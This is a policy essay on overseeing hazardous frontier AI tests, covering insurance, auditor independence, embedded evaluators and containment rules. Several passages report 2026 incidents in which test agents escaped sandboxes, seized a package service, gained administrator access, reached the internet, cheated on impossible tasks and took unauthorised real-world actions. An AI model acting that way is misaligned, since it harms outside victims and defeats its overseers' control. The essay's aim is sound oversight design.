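An insurer, unlike a paid verifier, has to pay for the harm when it misjudges a risk. Suppose a developer runs ten tests a year like the one in the containment example, and the law makes the developer pay for all the harm they cause. It would pay an average of $20 million a year with the usual containment and $2 million with the extra containment. A verifier that wrongly approves the usual containment may lose its licence or its reputation, but it doesn't pay for the breach. An insurer that makes the same mistake and charges $2 million a year for cover will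 lose $18 million a year on average.

If the insurer prices the risk correctly, the developer can save $18 million in premiums by spending $10 million on containment. The saving doesn't depend on the developer's own view of the risk, so it is a reason to buy containment even if the developer believes its tests are safe. In the earlier example, an overconfident developer refused to pay $1 million for containment because it thought this would prevent only $900,000 of harm per test. A $1.8 million reduction in its premium would persuade it to buy the containment.

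Weil's historical example is Underwriters Laboratories, an American product-testing organisation that began in 1894 with the backing of fire insurers. The insurers needed honest advice about electricity because they paid when buildings burned. Manufacturers now pay for the tests. Weil thinks this still works because the people a toaster might hurt are usually the ones who bought it. When an AI test fails, the people harmed are more often not the ones who bought the product.

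Insurance can also make people less careful because someone else will pay for the accident, a problem economists call moral hazard. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, notes that researchers have documented cases where insurers reduced harm and cases where they failed to. In a later article for LawAI, he argues that insurers help most when their customers already had too little reason to take care. The owner of a fireproof house gains nothing from the protection it gives the neighbours, but an insurer that covers the whole street does. By the same reasoning, an insurer that covered Google, Meta and Anthropic would have had a strong interest in how Irregular set up its tests.

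Cyber insurance is a less encouraging precedent. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that this market took about 20 years to mature and never developed the means to check whether customers had the protections they claimed. As a result, insurers could price the risk but did little to reduce it. CSIS sees the same problem in AI, where insurers often can't tell which models a customer uses or how it controls them. A legal requirement to buy cover would give insurers more leverage to inspect frontier developers, which could not operate without it, but insurers would still need to hire people who could understand what they were inspecting.

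### Rare, correlated and very large losses

Insurers can sell a policy without a long record of accidents. Weil points out that they covered satellites before any had failed and nuclear reactors before any had melted down. Setting the right premium is harder. If several insurers compete for a developer, it will tend to choose the lowest premium, which may come from the insurer that underestimates the risk most. That insurer soon loses money and corrects its mistake if accidents are common. But when disasters are rare, a bad insurer can go undetected for as long as a bad verifier, and it could collect premiums for decades before a disaster exposes its mistake.

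Faults shared by many companies are also hard to insure. Suppose an insurer covers 100 companies, and each has a 1% chance a year of a $100 million claim. On average, the insurer pays $100 million a year. If the accidents are unrelated, it will pay more than $500 million in fewer than one year in a thousand. If one fault would hit all 100 companies together, the average is the same, but about once a century the insurer will owe $10 billion. According to AI Central's *The coverage gap*, the insurance broker Aon thinks insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million to $500 million at one company but not a failure across many. Frontier developers are few and share contractors such as Irregular, so insurers can't easily spread this risk.

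The cover on sale is also small. Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle* reports that Munich Re, one of the largest reinsurers, caps its policy for errors by AI models at $50 million. George Lewin-Smith, who runs a British AI insurer, says cover worth billions of dollars "just doesn't exist on planet Earth". National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question* reports that Anthropic warned investors before its planned share sale that even the whole insurance industry might not be able to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

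Weil accepts that premiums will not reflect the most extreme risks, because an insurer that would go bankrupt in a catastrophe has no more at stake than a paid auditor. He therefore wants insurers to publish their risk assessments and be liable for false ones, and he would keep public oversight of the risks that premiums leave out. He also expects that precautions against ordinary break-ins, such as stronger containment and closer monitoring, will make catastrophes less likely.

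There are several ideas for paying for larger losses:

- After a nuclear accident, the Price-Anderson Act requires every American reactor operator to contribute. A similar rule for AI would give each developer a reason to care about its rivals' tests. But the Act also caps the industry's total liability, so victims of a very large accident depend on Congress for the rest.
- The government could share the cost, as it does for terrorism. Unless it charged developers for this protection, taxpayers would be subsidising the risk.
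- Trout proposes a compulsory government scheme in which developers pay a fee for each training run. He would base the fee on effective computing power, which takes account of better algorithms. If nothing else affected the fee, it would not reward a developer for better containment.
- Investors could buy catastrophe bonds, which pay them interest in normal years but cost them their money if a defined disaster happens. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* suggests that regulators could make these compulsory too.

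Weil would also let courts award punitive damages after a near miss. If a court found that a failed test had carried a one-in-1,000 chance of a $100 billion catastrophe, the developer would pay an extra $100 million. Of these measures, only this one charges the developer for a catastrophe that didn't happen, while it can still pay. But judges and juries would have to estimate a risk that specialists can't agree on, and a developer that expected such awards would have more reason to hide its near misses.

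### What a safe harbour buys

A safe harbour protects a developer from some or all liability if it meets stated conditions. Ball's proposal would fully protect a certified developer from claims over what users do with its models. Other versions only help the developer in court. Fathom has argued for a rebuttable presumption that a certified developer met a heightened standard of care, according to Digital Watch's *Who Watches the Watchers Building Trust in AI Governance*. The victim could still win, but would have to produce evidence to overcome the presumption. Connecticut passed a law in spring 2026 that lets the state approve up to five verifiers in a pilot scheme. Their certification would also help developers in court without fully protecting them.

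With a promise of legal protection, developers know beforehand what they must do to avoid a ruinous judgment. The public can benefit too if the promise persuades developers to accept audits or publish information they would otherwise keep secret. This matters most where lawmakers can't or won't require these steps. Once Congress or a state makes audits compulsory, it has much less reason to offer legal protection in exchange for them.

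Outsiders may lose their compensation and also their best way of finding out what happened, since a lawsuit can force a company to hand over internal records. They also lose some protection against the next accident. Weil objects that a full shield replaces a developer's broad incentive to reduce risk with a narrow incentive to do whatever earns the certificate. In the containment example, a full shield could easily reduce the developer's share of the harm below 56%, the level at which the extra containment is worth buying. Whether the developer added it would then depend on whether the verifier had thought to require it.

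Mondaq's *AI Regulation In Insurance* reports that some people in government and the AI industry also oppose a liability shield, arguing that exposure to lawsuits is what makes developers manage their risks. LawAI's comments to California suggest a better way to limit such a shield. Developers, customers and suppliers can agree by contract who will pay if something goes wrong, but strangers can't. A safe harbour limited to claims by people who deal with the developer would leave strangers' claims intact.

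## Who chooses, pays and admits the outside evaluators

Verifiers, insurers and public agencies would all need outsiders to examine a company's models and tests. At present the company usually chooses these outsiders and sometimes pays them. Weil objects to licensed verifiers because of this conflict of interest. Keith reports that at the December panel where lawmakers and industry debated audits, the Utah legislator Doug Fiefia said his state was considering whether to require them and how to handle the same conflict.

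This is the first question on which the positions differ. Under self-governance and the FRONTIER Act, the developer hires its own evaluator. Supporters of direct regulation would have a public authority choose the evaluator, and Weil would give the job to an insurer with its own money at risk.

An evaluator's independence depends on who selects it, who pays it, who decides what it can see, and who decides what it can publish. An evaluator can be independent in one of these respects but not in the others. For example, METR took no fee for the Hugging Face inquiry, but OpenAI controlled its scope.

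### The Gujarat trial

The best evidence on who chooses and pays evaluators comes from pollution audits of factories in Gujarat, a state in western India. Since 1996, Gujarat has required plants with a high potential for pollution to submit a yearly audit. Each plant hired and paid an auditor, who visited three times a year, measured the pollution and reported to the plant and the state regulator. The scheme had safeguards on paper: auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for false reports.

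The safeguards didn't work. The regulator, the auditors and the plants all said the audits were unreliable, according to *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. Many auditors probably did not take all the samples.

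Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to try a different arrangement over two years, starting in 2009. Their sample was all 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat that had to have this type of audit. They randomly put about half of the plants into a treatment group and made four changes there:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
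3. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Duflo and colleagues call these visits back-checks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The more accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

The other plants continued to hire and pay their own auditors. Near the end of the second year, the engineers also back-checked some of these plants, without telling the auditors that this might happen.

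At plants that chose their own auditors, the auditors reported 93% of readings for airborne particles as within the legal limit, but 59% of the back-check readings were above it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just under the limit, where they would attract little attention. Across all pollutants, these auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as compliant. Auditors in the treatment group were 80% less likely to do this, with a false-report rate of about 5%.

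Fifteen of the 34 audit firms worked in both groups in the second year. These firms reported more pollution where the new rules applied, so the improvement didn't come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

Pollution also fell in the treatment group, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the fall was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts, probably because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for them. As a result, the share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. The estimated reduction depends partly on a few untreated plants with extremely high readings, and it shrinks to 0.11 standard deviations when Duflo and colleagues cap the top 1% of readings.

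The trial can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because every treated plant got all of them. Duflo and colleagues found that reported pollution jumped in the treatment group just as accuracy pay began, which suggests that the pay had a separate effect. They also argue that the changes depend on each other. Without random assignment, for example, an auditor who faced back-checks could still win clients with a reputation for leniency.

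Before the trial, Gujarat already certified its auditors and made them rotate, but the plants still chose and paid them, and the auditors misreported more than a quarter of readings. An AI law that licenses verifiers but lets developers hire them could fail in the same way.

### Credit ratings

Issuers pay credit rating agencies to rate their securities. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the agencies gave their highest rating to tens of thousands of securities backed by American mortgages. In 2011, the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress had set up, called the agencies "key enablers of the financial meltdown." It found that 83% of the mortgage securities to which Moody's gave its top rating in 2006 were later downgraded.

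Bad forecasts of house prices explain some of this, and an agency with no conflict of interest could have made them too. But Duflo and colleagues cite two studies suggesting that the conflict also contributed. Griffin and Tang found that, within one agency, the team that monitored ratings afterwards was more accurate than the business-oriented team that issued them. Strobl and Xia compared an agency paid by issuers with one paid by investors, and found that the two agencies' ratings of the same companies differed more when the issuer-paid agency had more business at stake.

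Reforms have mostly left issuers to choose and pay the agencies that rate their securities. In 2008, New York's attorney general got the agencies to charge upfront, which made it harder for an issuer to shop around and pay only for the rating it liked. In 2010, Congress told the Securities and Exchange Commission to study a system in which an independent body would assign agencies to some securities. The commission studied the system but never set it up.

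### Boeing's employees as certifiers

The Boeing employees who did certification work on the 737 MAX for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had excellent access, knew the aircraft and worked beside its designers, but Boeing selected and paid them.

In its 2020 final report on the two crashes, the House transportation committee found that this structure created inherent conflicts of interest. It documented several cases in which these employees failed to alert the FAA to possible safety problems. In a 2016 internal Boeing survey that the committee obtained, 39% of respondents said they felt undue pressure. A separate international review commissioned by the FAA found in 2019 that the agency was not adequately aware of the flight-control software involved in both crashes.

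In December 2020, Congress passed a law that still lets manufacturers select employees to do certification work for the FAA, but requires the FAA to approve each one and penalizes managers who interfere with them. Brundage and colleagues conclude from the case that auditors need to check technical claims themselves instead of relying on the company's word.

Developers now promise some evaluators the same access as employees. Boeing's certifiers were employees, so the Boeing case is a reason not to treat deep access as a substitute for independence.

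### What carries over to AI

The temptation to please the client carries over to AI almost unchanged, but the Gujarat remedies transfer less evenly.

Central payment would be easy to copy. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a limited audit costs $300,000 to $600,000 and a more thorough one $1 million or more, though they stress that these figures are loose. For Meridian, the invented developer that spends about $13 billion a year on AI, paying $1 million into a common fund would add less than 0.01% to that spending. Central payment may also be the only way to avoid financial dependence. Auditing rules in other fields often treat a client as a threat to independence once it provides 10% or 15% of a firm's fees. An evaluator paid equally by six frontier developers, with no other clients, would get about 17% of its fees from each.

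Random assignment suits AI evaluation less well because evaluators specialise. Any of Gujarat's certified auditors could measure smoke, but a group that studies how models work internally can't necessarily judge whether a test network is secure. A public body could instead choose an evaluator with the right skills for each task. The developer could object to a conflict of interest or a security risk but would have no general veto.

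Back-checks are also harder for AI models than for chimneys. Two engineers who measure the same chimney should get similar numbers, but competent evaluators may disagree about a model because one was better at drawing out its abilities. Repeating a test with the same model and settings would still expose invented or selectively reported results.

Random checks would also work slowly because there are so few audits. Suppose an evaluator softens one finding a year and officials recheck 20% of its work. They would need a little over three years to have an even chance of catching a softened finding. With so few frontier developers, officials could recheck part of every audit.

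The trial provides little evidence about access or publication, because Gujarat's auditors measured a known list of pollutants and had to send their reports to the regulator. It does show how much an audit's effect depends on who receives the report. In the year before the trial, Gujarat's regulator cut off utilities to about 10% of the plants that later submitted audits. American developers face no comparable penalty for a bad evaluation, so more honest reports might change their behaviour less.

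### The embedded agreements of 2026

There is some precedent for evaluators working inside a developer. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Supporting External Safety Research* (2025) compared seven developers and recorded employee-level access at only one, Anthropic, which had given it to Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. He later helped investigate the Hugging Face breach. Such access became a standing promise in the autumn of 2026, and the White House Accord reinforced that promise by committing its signatories to outside evaluation.

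Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Faculty, Accenture's AI business, is leading the work. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic will pay Accenture directly. The evaluators are to watch training, speak to staff and examine how Anthropic builds and deploys its models. Anthropic acknowledges that nobody has settled the standards for evaluators' access, reporting and funding. It has also discussed pilots with nonprofits that would use their own money.

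A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that an embedded evaluator should have no other significant commercial business with the company it assesses. Accenture doesn't meet that standard for Anthropic, because the two already run a joint business group under a partnership they announced in December 2025. Paying for the evaluation from a central fund would not change that. A firm that earned $1 million from an audit and $100 million from other work with the developer (both invented figures) would have far more reason to protect the other work.

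OpenAI's agreements, which it announced on 16 November, are with four specialist research groups. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* sets out their tasks:

- Apollo Research will study whether models could secretly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
- METR will assess alignment and monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.
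- Transluce will look for gaps in the alignment tests that OpenAI runs after training.
- Goodfire will analyse models during training to help find and correct unwanted behaviour.

OpenAI says the assessors receive "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", which can include source code, training data and monitoring systems. But Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of the evaluator's team and can choose which staff they speak to. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the article's criticisms are based largely on terms that OpenAI and the evaluators published.

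The table scores the five arrangements on the four controls. A dash means that the published accounts cited here don't give the term.

| Arrangement | Selection | Payment | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and Accenture | Anthropic chose | Anthropic pays | Comparable to an employee's | Standards not settled |
| OpenAI and Apollo Research | OpenAI chose | — | Four months inside the company, including some unreleased models; OpenAI picks the interviewees and can withhold material | Reports planned |
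| OpenAI and METR | OpenAI chose | None, under METR's general policy | "Agreed access"; narrower in scope than METR's own proposal | Reports planned |
| OpenAI and Transluce | OpenAI chose | — | Only models, documents and researchers that OpenAI approves beforehand | Reports planned |
| OpenAI and Goodfire | OpenAI chose | — | "Deep access" to models and systems | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers; Goodfire will also publish findings |

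All five do badly on selection. The developers have chosen respected specialists, but they can decline to invite them back.

METR has the smallest financial conflict of interest among the outside evaluators. *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* states that METR accepts no compensation for its evaluations, although developers provide access and free use of their models. METR still needs the developers' goodwill to continue this work, and that pressure affected some of the editing of the Hugging Face report.

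Anthropic's promise to Accenture offers the most access. METR's standard, quoted in Mother Jones, is that outsiders should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as "an employee studying similar questions". Of OpenAI's four agreements, the one with Transluce is furthest from that standard. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the Accord and didn't mention Altman's earlier pledge of employee-level access. He hopes the agreements are a step towards that level of access.

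### Who has the last word on publication

Two METR evaluations from 2026 had very different publication terms. METR (2026) disclosed at the top of its June report on GPT-5.6 Sol that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve the text. For METR's September report on Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic could review and edit the summary, but METR approved the final version. Readers cannot tell whether either company used its power to change a conclusion. The September terms are still better because METR could refuse an edit, whereas OpenAI could have prevented publication of the June report.

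Developers can fairly ask for some delay before evaluators publish, because immediately revealing a way around a model's safeguards would help attackers. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's principles for assessors include time to fix findings before publication, and the protocols in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also provide for disclosure periods. Software security has a workable precedent, in which many researchers give a company 90 days to repair a flaw and then publish whether or not it has done so. A fixed deadline protects users during the repair without letting the developer delay publication indefinitely.

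Brundage and colleagues propose letting the company correct factual errors and respond to draft findings, with its objections recorded. The full report would go to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators. The public would get a summary and the auditor's statement that it is fair. An arbitrator could settle disputes about what to remove.

### What each level of access can establish

An evaluation may be favourable only because the evaluator saw very little. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to show how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve.

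| Level | Length and rough cost | Access | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Queries to several versions of a model, with safeguards on or off; some internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in safeguards | Abilities that need skilled prompting; undisclosed models; gaps between paperwork and practice |
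| 2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Partial access to the model's workings; sample logs; incident records; interviews across the company | Negligence; selective reporting of results; broken internal rules | Problems outside the sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| 3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Full access to all models, and authority to examine any system or decision | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself |
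| 4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden runs | Entirely new methods of evasion |

Level 1 was already possible when the proposal appeared in January 2026, and Brundage and colleagues expected Level 2 to become feasible by the middle of the year. They recommended Level 1 as the minimum for frontier AI and Level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. If investment began soon, they thought Level 3 might be ready in early 2027 and Level 4 late that year, but they were unsure of both.

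METR's June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol looks like Level 1. OpenAI gave METR access to the finished model, a version without guardrails and the model's unedited reasoning, and answered a questionnaire. METR published on 26 June. Eleven days later, OpenAI began the test that led to the Hugging Face breach. Most of the attacking agents ran on a different, internal model, and METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol could not have assessed that model or the network around the test. Brundage and colleagues call this mistake "portfolio blindness", where an auditor examines a company's most visible system and overlooks a riskier one.

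A Level 2 audit would have had a better chance of finding the problem. Its auditors would have seen records of previous incidents and interviewed staff in several departments, so they might have learned of the warnings that OpenAI missed in May and June. But they examine samples, so they could still have missed the problem. Level 3 auditors would have had the authority to investigate it as far as they needed to.

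An outside evaluation may also not cover the released product if the developer changes it after the evaluator has finished. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute could not verify the safeguards in the final version of GPT-5.5. OpenAI said its own outside red-teaming had confirmed that the safeguards blocked all verified high-severity attempts to get around the cyber protections. That may be true, but the institute's work couldn't establish it. A Level 2 auditor would check that the model being examined is the one the company deploys.

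OpenAI's agreement with Apollo lasts as long as a Level 2 audit and gives Apollo some of the same access. It falls short of Level 2 because OpenAI can withhold material and choose interviewees, while a Level 2 auditor is supposed to rely mainly on evidence it has gathered itself. Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture could not reach Level 3 however much Accenture saw, because someone other than the audited company must pay for a Level 3 audit.

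### Security and trade secrets

Developers object that every additional person with deep access increases the risk of theft. A frontier model's files are very valuable to rivals and hostile governments, and Brundage and colleagues note that thieves have already taken research secrets from at least two frontier companies. An evaluator that works for several developers could also reveal one company's methods to another, even by accident.

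Other industries let outsiders examine valuable secrets under controlled conditions. Brundage and colleagues suggest several methods that AI companies could copy:

- Evaluators can work at the developer's offices, on computers that the developer supplies and monitors. Nothing sensitive then has to leave the building.
- In a company merger, a "clean team" sees a rival's confidential records but stays out of decisions where that knowledge would be an unfair advantage. Evaluators who work for several developers could accept similar restrictions.
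- Different evaluators can each examine one part of a company, so that no individual knows everything.
- A secure enclave, which is a protected area of a computer chip, can run a test without showing the evaluator the model or the developer the test questions. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried this with software called PySyft, but only on small systems that were not in public use.

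Confidentiality agreements and professional penalties would support all of these. The evaluator's tests also need protection, because a developer that sees them could train its next model to pass them. Brundage and colleagues therefore want companies to promise not to keep or train on the test material without permission. Monitoring the computers makes this harder, since it could expose the tests to the developer. One solution would be for a separate security team to watch for theft without passing the tests to the people who train the models.

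These methods address much of the security objection, at least for reading documents, interviewing staff and running tests on site. They are less mature for full access to a frontier model's files. With these methods, the developer also does not need to choose the interviewees for security reasons, because an employee can speak to an evaluator in a secure room no matter who arranged the meeting.

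Companies will sometimes have good reasons to refuse an auditor access. When they don't, Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to draw a negative conclusion, as financial auditors do when a client withholds records. This would discourage refusals, whereas OpenAI's terms with Apollo let OpenAI withhold material for "technical infeasibility, security risks, or IP protection". Independent arbitration would help establish whether a company is withholding material because it poses a real security risk or because it is embarrassing.

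### Researchers who test without an invitation

Some evaluators don't need a company to admit them, because they test products that anyone can use. The company doesn't choose them, pay them or edit their reports, so it lacks three of the four controls over them. It still controls their access, because they can't examine a model before its release and the company can close their accounts.

They also take a legal risk. Getting a model to produce something dangerous usually breaks the developer's terms of use, and the developer could sue. In 2022, the US Justice Department told prosecutors not to bring hacking charges over good-faith security research. But the policy doesn't stop companies from suing, and it may not cover testing a model for bias or dangerous advice rather than a conventional security flaw. In 2024, the US Copyright Office declined to recommend exempting AI research from the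 law against bypassing digital locks. It reasoned that the obstacles to this research came mainly from companies' control over their own services.

In 2024, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, proposed that AI developers make two promises to outside researchers. Under a legal safe harbour, developers would not sue researchers who acted in good faith and reported flaws responsibly. They would also offer a technical safe harbour, agreeing not to suspend researchers' accounts for the same work. An independent organisation, such as a university, could vet applicants to keep criminals from posing as researchers.

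Unlike a liability shield for developers, this kind of safe harbour protects people who look for faults without reducing the legal rights of people injured by them. Brundage and colleagues also recommend legal protection for good-faith research and auditing, provided it leaves no gap in liability and auditors follow established good practice.

The condition matters most for tests of hacking ability. A researcher who gives a public model tools and an internet connection could cause a break-in like those at Irregular, and would have less money to compensate the victim. A safe harbour should therefore cover the researcher's dealings with the developer but leave outsiders free to sue if the test reaches their systems.

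## What limits could be placed on the tests themselves

A private company can't launch a rocket from American soil until the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) accepts the danger to people on the ground, but a frontier developer in the United States can test an AI model's hacking ability with its safeguards off without telling any authority beforehand. The four positions differ on whether that should change. Supporters of self-governance would leave the decision with the developer, guided at most by a published standard. A licensed verifier could object to a test with weak containment, and an insurer could refuse to cover it. Direct regulation could go further and require a public authority's permission before a test starts.

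The right limit depends partly on what went wrong. Infosecurity Magazine's *The Next AI Safety Challenge Isn't Intelligence, it's Authority* distinguishes OpenAI's breach, in which agents exploited a previously unknown flaw, from Anthropic's, in which a configuration error exposed real systems. A check before the test can find an open connection but is much less likely to find an unknown flaw. If agents exploit such a flaw, the best hope is to notice the escape and stop the run.

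### Proposals made after the July breach

Six days after OpenAI's disclosure, Ruby Scanlon and Janet Egan of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, published *Washington Can’t Afford to Ignore AI’s Warning Shot* (2026). They note that one of the models was internal and that no government body oversees what such models can do. They want the White House to extend Executive Order 14409, the existing federal framework for AI oversight, to powerful models that companies use only internally. They also propose raising the budget of CAISI, the American testing body, from about $10 million a year to between $59 million and $100 million. The British institute spends about $88 million. Officials would learn more about the models under these proposals, but developers would still control how to test them, since Scanlon and Egan don't ask for a permit before each test.

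Aalok Mehta, who directs the AI centre at the think tank CSIS, blames both the developers' security practices and the regulatory structures around them. His commentary *Out of Bounds* (2026) appears to go further than Scanlon and Egan on containment. A summary by the university UDLAP, also titled *Out of Bounds*, lists enforceable containment standards, mandatory reporting of testing breaches and stronger evaluation mandates.

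In *How Congress Should Investigate Threat from Rogue AI Agents*, Amos Toh (2026) of the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, wants the government to examine systemic failures as a first step toward meaningful regulation. That is sensible, because nobody outside OpenAI has published a check of the warnings the company missed. But an inquiry could take months, and developers will keep testing in the meantime.

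### A published standard

The nearest thing to a public containment standard is *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, which the federal agencies NIST, NSA and CISA issued on 16 October 2026. It sets out ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* (gHale, 2026) notes that the practices apply especially to unreleased models and models with reduced safeguards.

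National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* describes a structured risk assessment before a run. The run should start only when the organisation's leaders are satisfied with the risk. After an incident, the organisation should restart only once it has verified that its strengthened controls would have caught what happened, for instance by replaying the agent's actions, and has recorded the risk that remains.

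NIST, NSA and CISA define a "control incident" as significant uninstructed action by an agent that compromises the limits its operator has set, whether or not it affects an outsider. By that definition, OpenAI had one by 5 July at the latest, when it found that agents had taken control of its package service. If it had followed the practices, it would have tested the repair against the agents' earlier behaviour before resuming on 7 July. That might well have prevented the breach, since agents were back on the internet about three hours after the first one started.

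No developer has to follow the practices, though doing so would take only some staff time and perhaps add a few days of delay. National Law Review predicts that they will become a benchmark for judging whether a developer acted reasonably, which would help victims in a negligence case. The agencies expect the details to keep changing as new technical solutions emerge. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports plans for a task group on monitoring and containing agents, which would include organisations that develop and evaluate them.

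### Notice and independent sign-off

A notice rule would require a developer to tell an authority, before a hazardous test, which model it was using, who was responsible for containment and whom to call in an emergency. Notice alone would not have stopped any of the 2026 tests, but it might have shortened the search for who was behind the July intrusion. Hugging Face reported that intrusion to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, and an authority with a register of current tests would have had a short list of companies to call.

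There would be little paperwork if each notice covered a whole programme of testing. A separate notice for each of the 141,000 runs that Anthropic reviewed would be useless. The developer would send a new notice when it changed the model, the test environment or the contractor, or after a near miss. The register would need good protection, since a thief could use it to find capable models with their safeguards off.

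Independent sign-off is more demanding, because someone outside the developer has to agree before the test starts. The federal practices leave this decision to the organisation's own leaders. The FAA's launch rules are slightly stricter. An operator must appoint a safety official who can examine every part of the operation, and the mission director must address all of that official's concerns, but the operator still chooses the official.

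An outside reviewer would have helped with OpenAI's July test only if OpenAI had been required to hand over the records of the earlier alerts. At Irregular, it might have been enough for a reviewer to ask for proof that the machines couldn't reach the internet. Anthropic and Irregular had different understandings of whether they could, and this simpler request would probably have exposed the misunderstanding.

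Sign-off wouldn't need a large staff. If six developers each started 50 hazardous test programmes a year, and each review took two people three days (all invented figures), the work would need about eight full-time reviewers. Developers would probably care more about the delay than about the reviewers' salaries.

### Monitoring and the power to stop a run

TechTarget's *What CISOs should take from the Hugging Face-OpenAI incident* quotes Rich Mogull, chief analyst at the industry body Cloud Security Alliance, describing OpenAI's July test as "a sandbox with a hole, and a system that appears to have been unmonitored". A rule could require companies to monitor every test run with safeguards off live and to have a person on duty with authority to end it.

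The FAA's rules on flight abort, which means deliberately ending a flight that has become dangerous, contain three ideas that would transfer well:

- The operator sets the limits for an abort before the flight, when nobody is under pressure to carry on.
- If tracking data becomes invalid and the rocket might cross a safety limit, the system must abort. Losing sight of the rocket is itself a reason to stop.
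- The limits must prevent a rocket from adding to the risk in uncontrolled areas once it can no longer complete a useful mission.

The last of these fits the July breach well. Most of the agents that tried to cheat had impossible tasks, so letting them continue added risk and produced little of the information the test was meant to gather. The operator may not know which tasks are impossible, but it could limit how long an agent keeps trying.

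Giving someone the authority to stop a run achieves little if they don't use it. On 27 June, OpenAI's on-call staff saw no need to stop the run. A better rule would make stopping the default and require a senior person to record the reasons for continuing. OpenAI's new process comes close to this for likely breaches of critical boundaries.

A government power to order a shutdown, as in Ted Lieu's bill, would be too slow for most break-ins. In July, the agents went from one machine to administrator access across several clusters in under 13 hours, and an official could have acted only after learning of the break-in. The main drawbacks of monitoring are the extra computing, about 20% in OpenAI's case, and the runs lost to false alarms.

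### Licensed facilities and banned tests

A public authority could license test facilities and allow the most hazardous tests only on premises it had inspected. One inspection of Irregular could have protected the tests it ran for three developers. OpenAI's research cluster would also have needed a licence, which the authority could have suspended after the takeover of the package service.

Licensing would be expensive, and a shortage of approved premises could delay urgent tests. It could also exclude university researchers who can't afford an approved site. If most developers ended up using the same few facilities, a fault at one of them would affect even more tests than the fault at Irregular did.

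A ban on hacking tests that combine disabled safeguards with live internet access would have stopped the UK AI Security Institute's test, but it would not have prevented the break-ins at Hugging Face and the companies affected by Irregular's tests. OpenAI believed its test was isolated, and Anthropic's models had been told that they had no internet access, so both developers would have thought they were obeying the ban. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* reports that the UK institute deliberately allowed internet access and disabled some safeguards to see the agents' full abilities.

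It would also have stopped the institute from learning how often agents would take unauthorised action in the real world. According to Eurasia Review, the institute reported on 4 August that this had happened in 10 of 122 runs. It found no resulting harm.

A temporary ban is easier to defend. The state attorneys general who wrote to OpenAI asked it to stop a type of testing only until the company could show that the testing was safe. In October 2014, the US government paused funding for certain experiments that could make influenza, SARS and MERS viruses more dangerous. It lifted the pause in December 2017, once it had a review process for such work.

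### How launch licensing limits the risk to strangers

American launch rules set numerical limits on the risk that a company may impose on people who have no part in the launch. *§ 450.101 Safety criteria*, in the eCFR, the government's online copy of federal regulations, gives the limits as of August 2026. A casualty is a death or serious injury.

| Who or what is at risk | Highest permitted risk per launch |
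|---|---|
| The public as a whole | 0.0001 expected casualties, or one in 10,000 launches |
| Any one member of the public | 1 in 1 million chance of becoming a casualty |
| Workers at neighbouring sites, as a group | 0.0002 expected casualties |
| Any one of those workers | 1 in 100,000 chance of becoming a casualty |
| An asset critical to national interests | 1 in 1,000 chance that it stops working |

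Suppose a rocket has a 5% chance of breaking up over land, and a break-up there would cause 0.004 casualties on average (both figures are invented). The expected number of casualties is 0.05 × 0.004, or 0.0002, which is twice the limit for the public, so the operator can't launch. If it moves the flight path to an area with a third as many people, the figure falls to about 0.00007 and the launch meets this limit. The operator could instead meet it by making the rocket more reliable. The rule sets the acceptable risk but lets the company choose many of the precautions.

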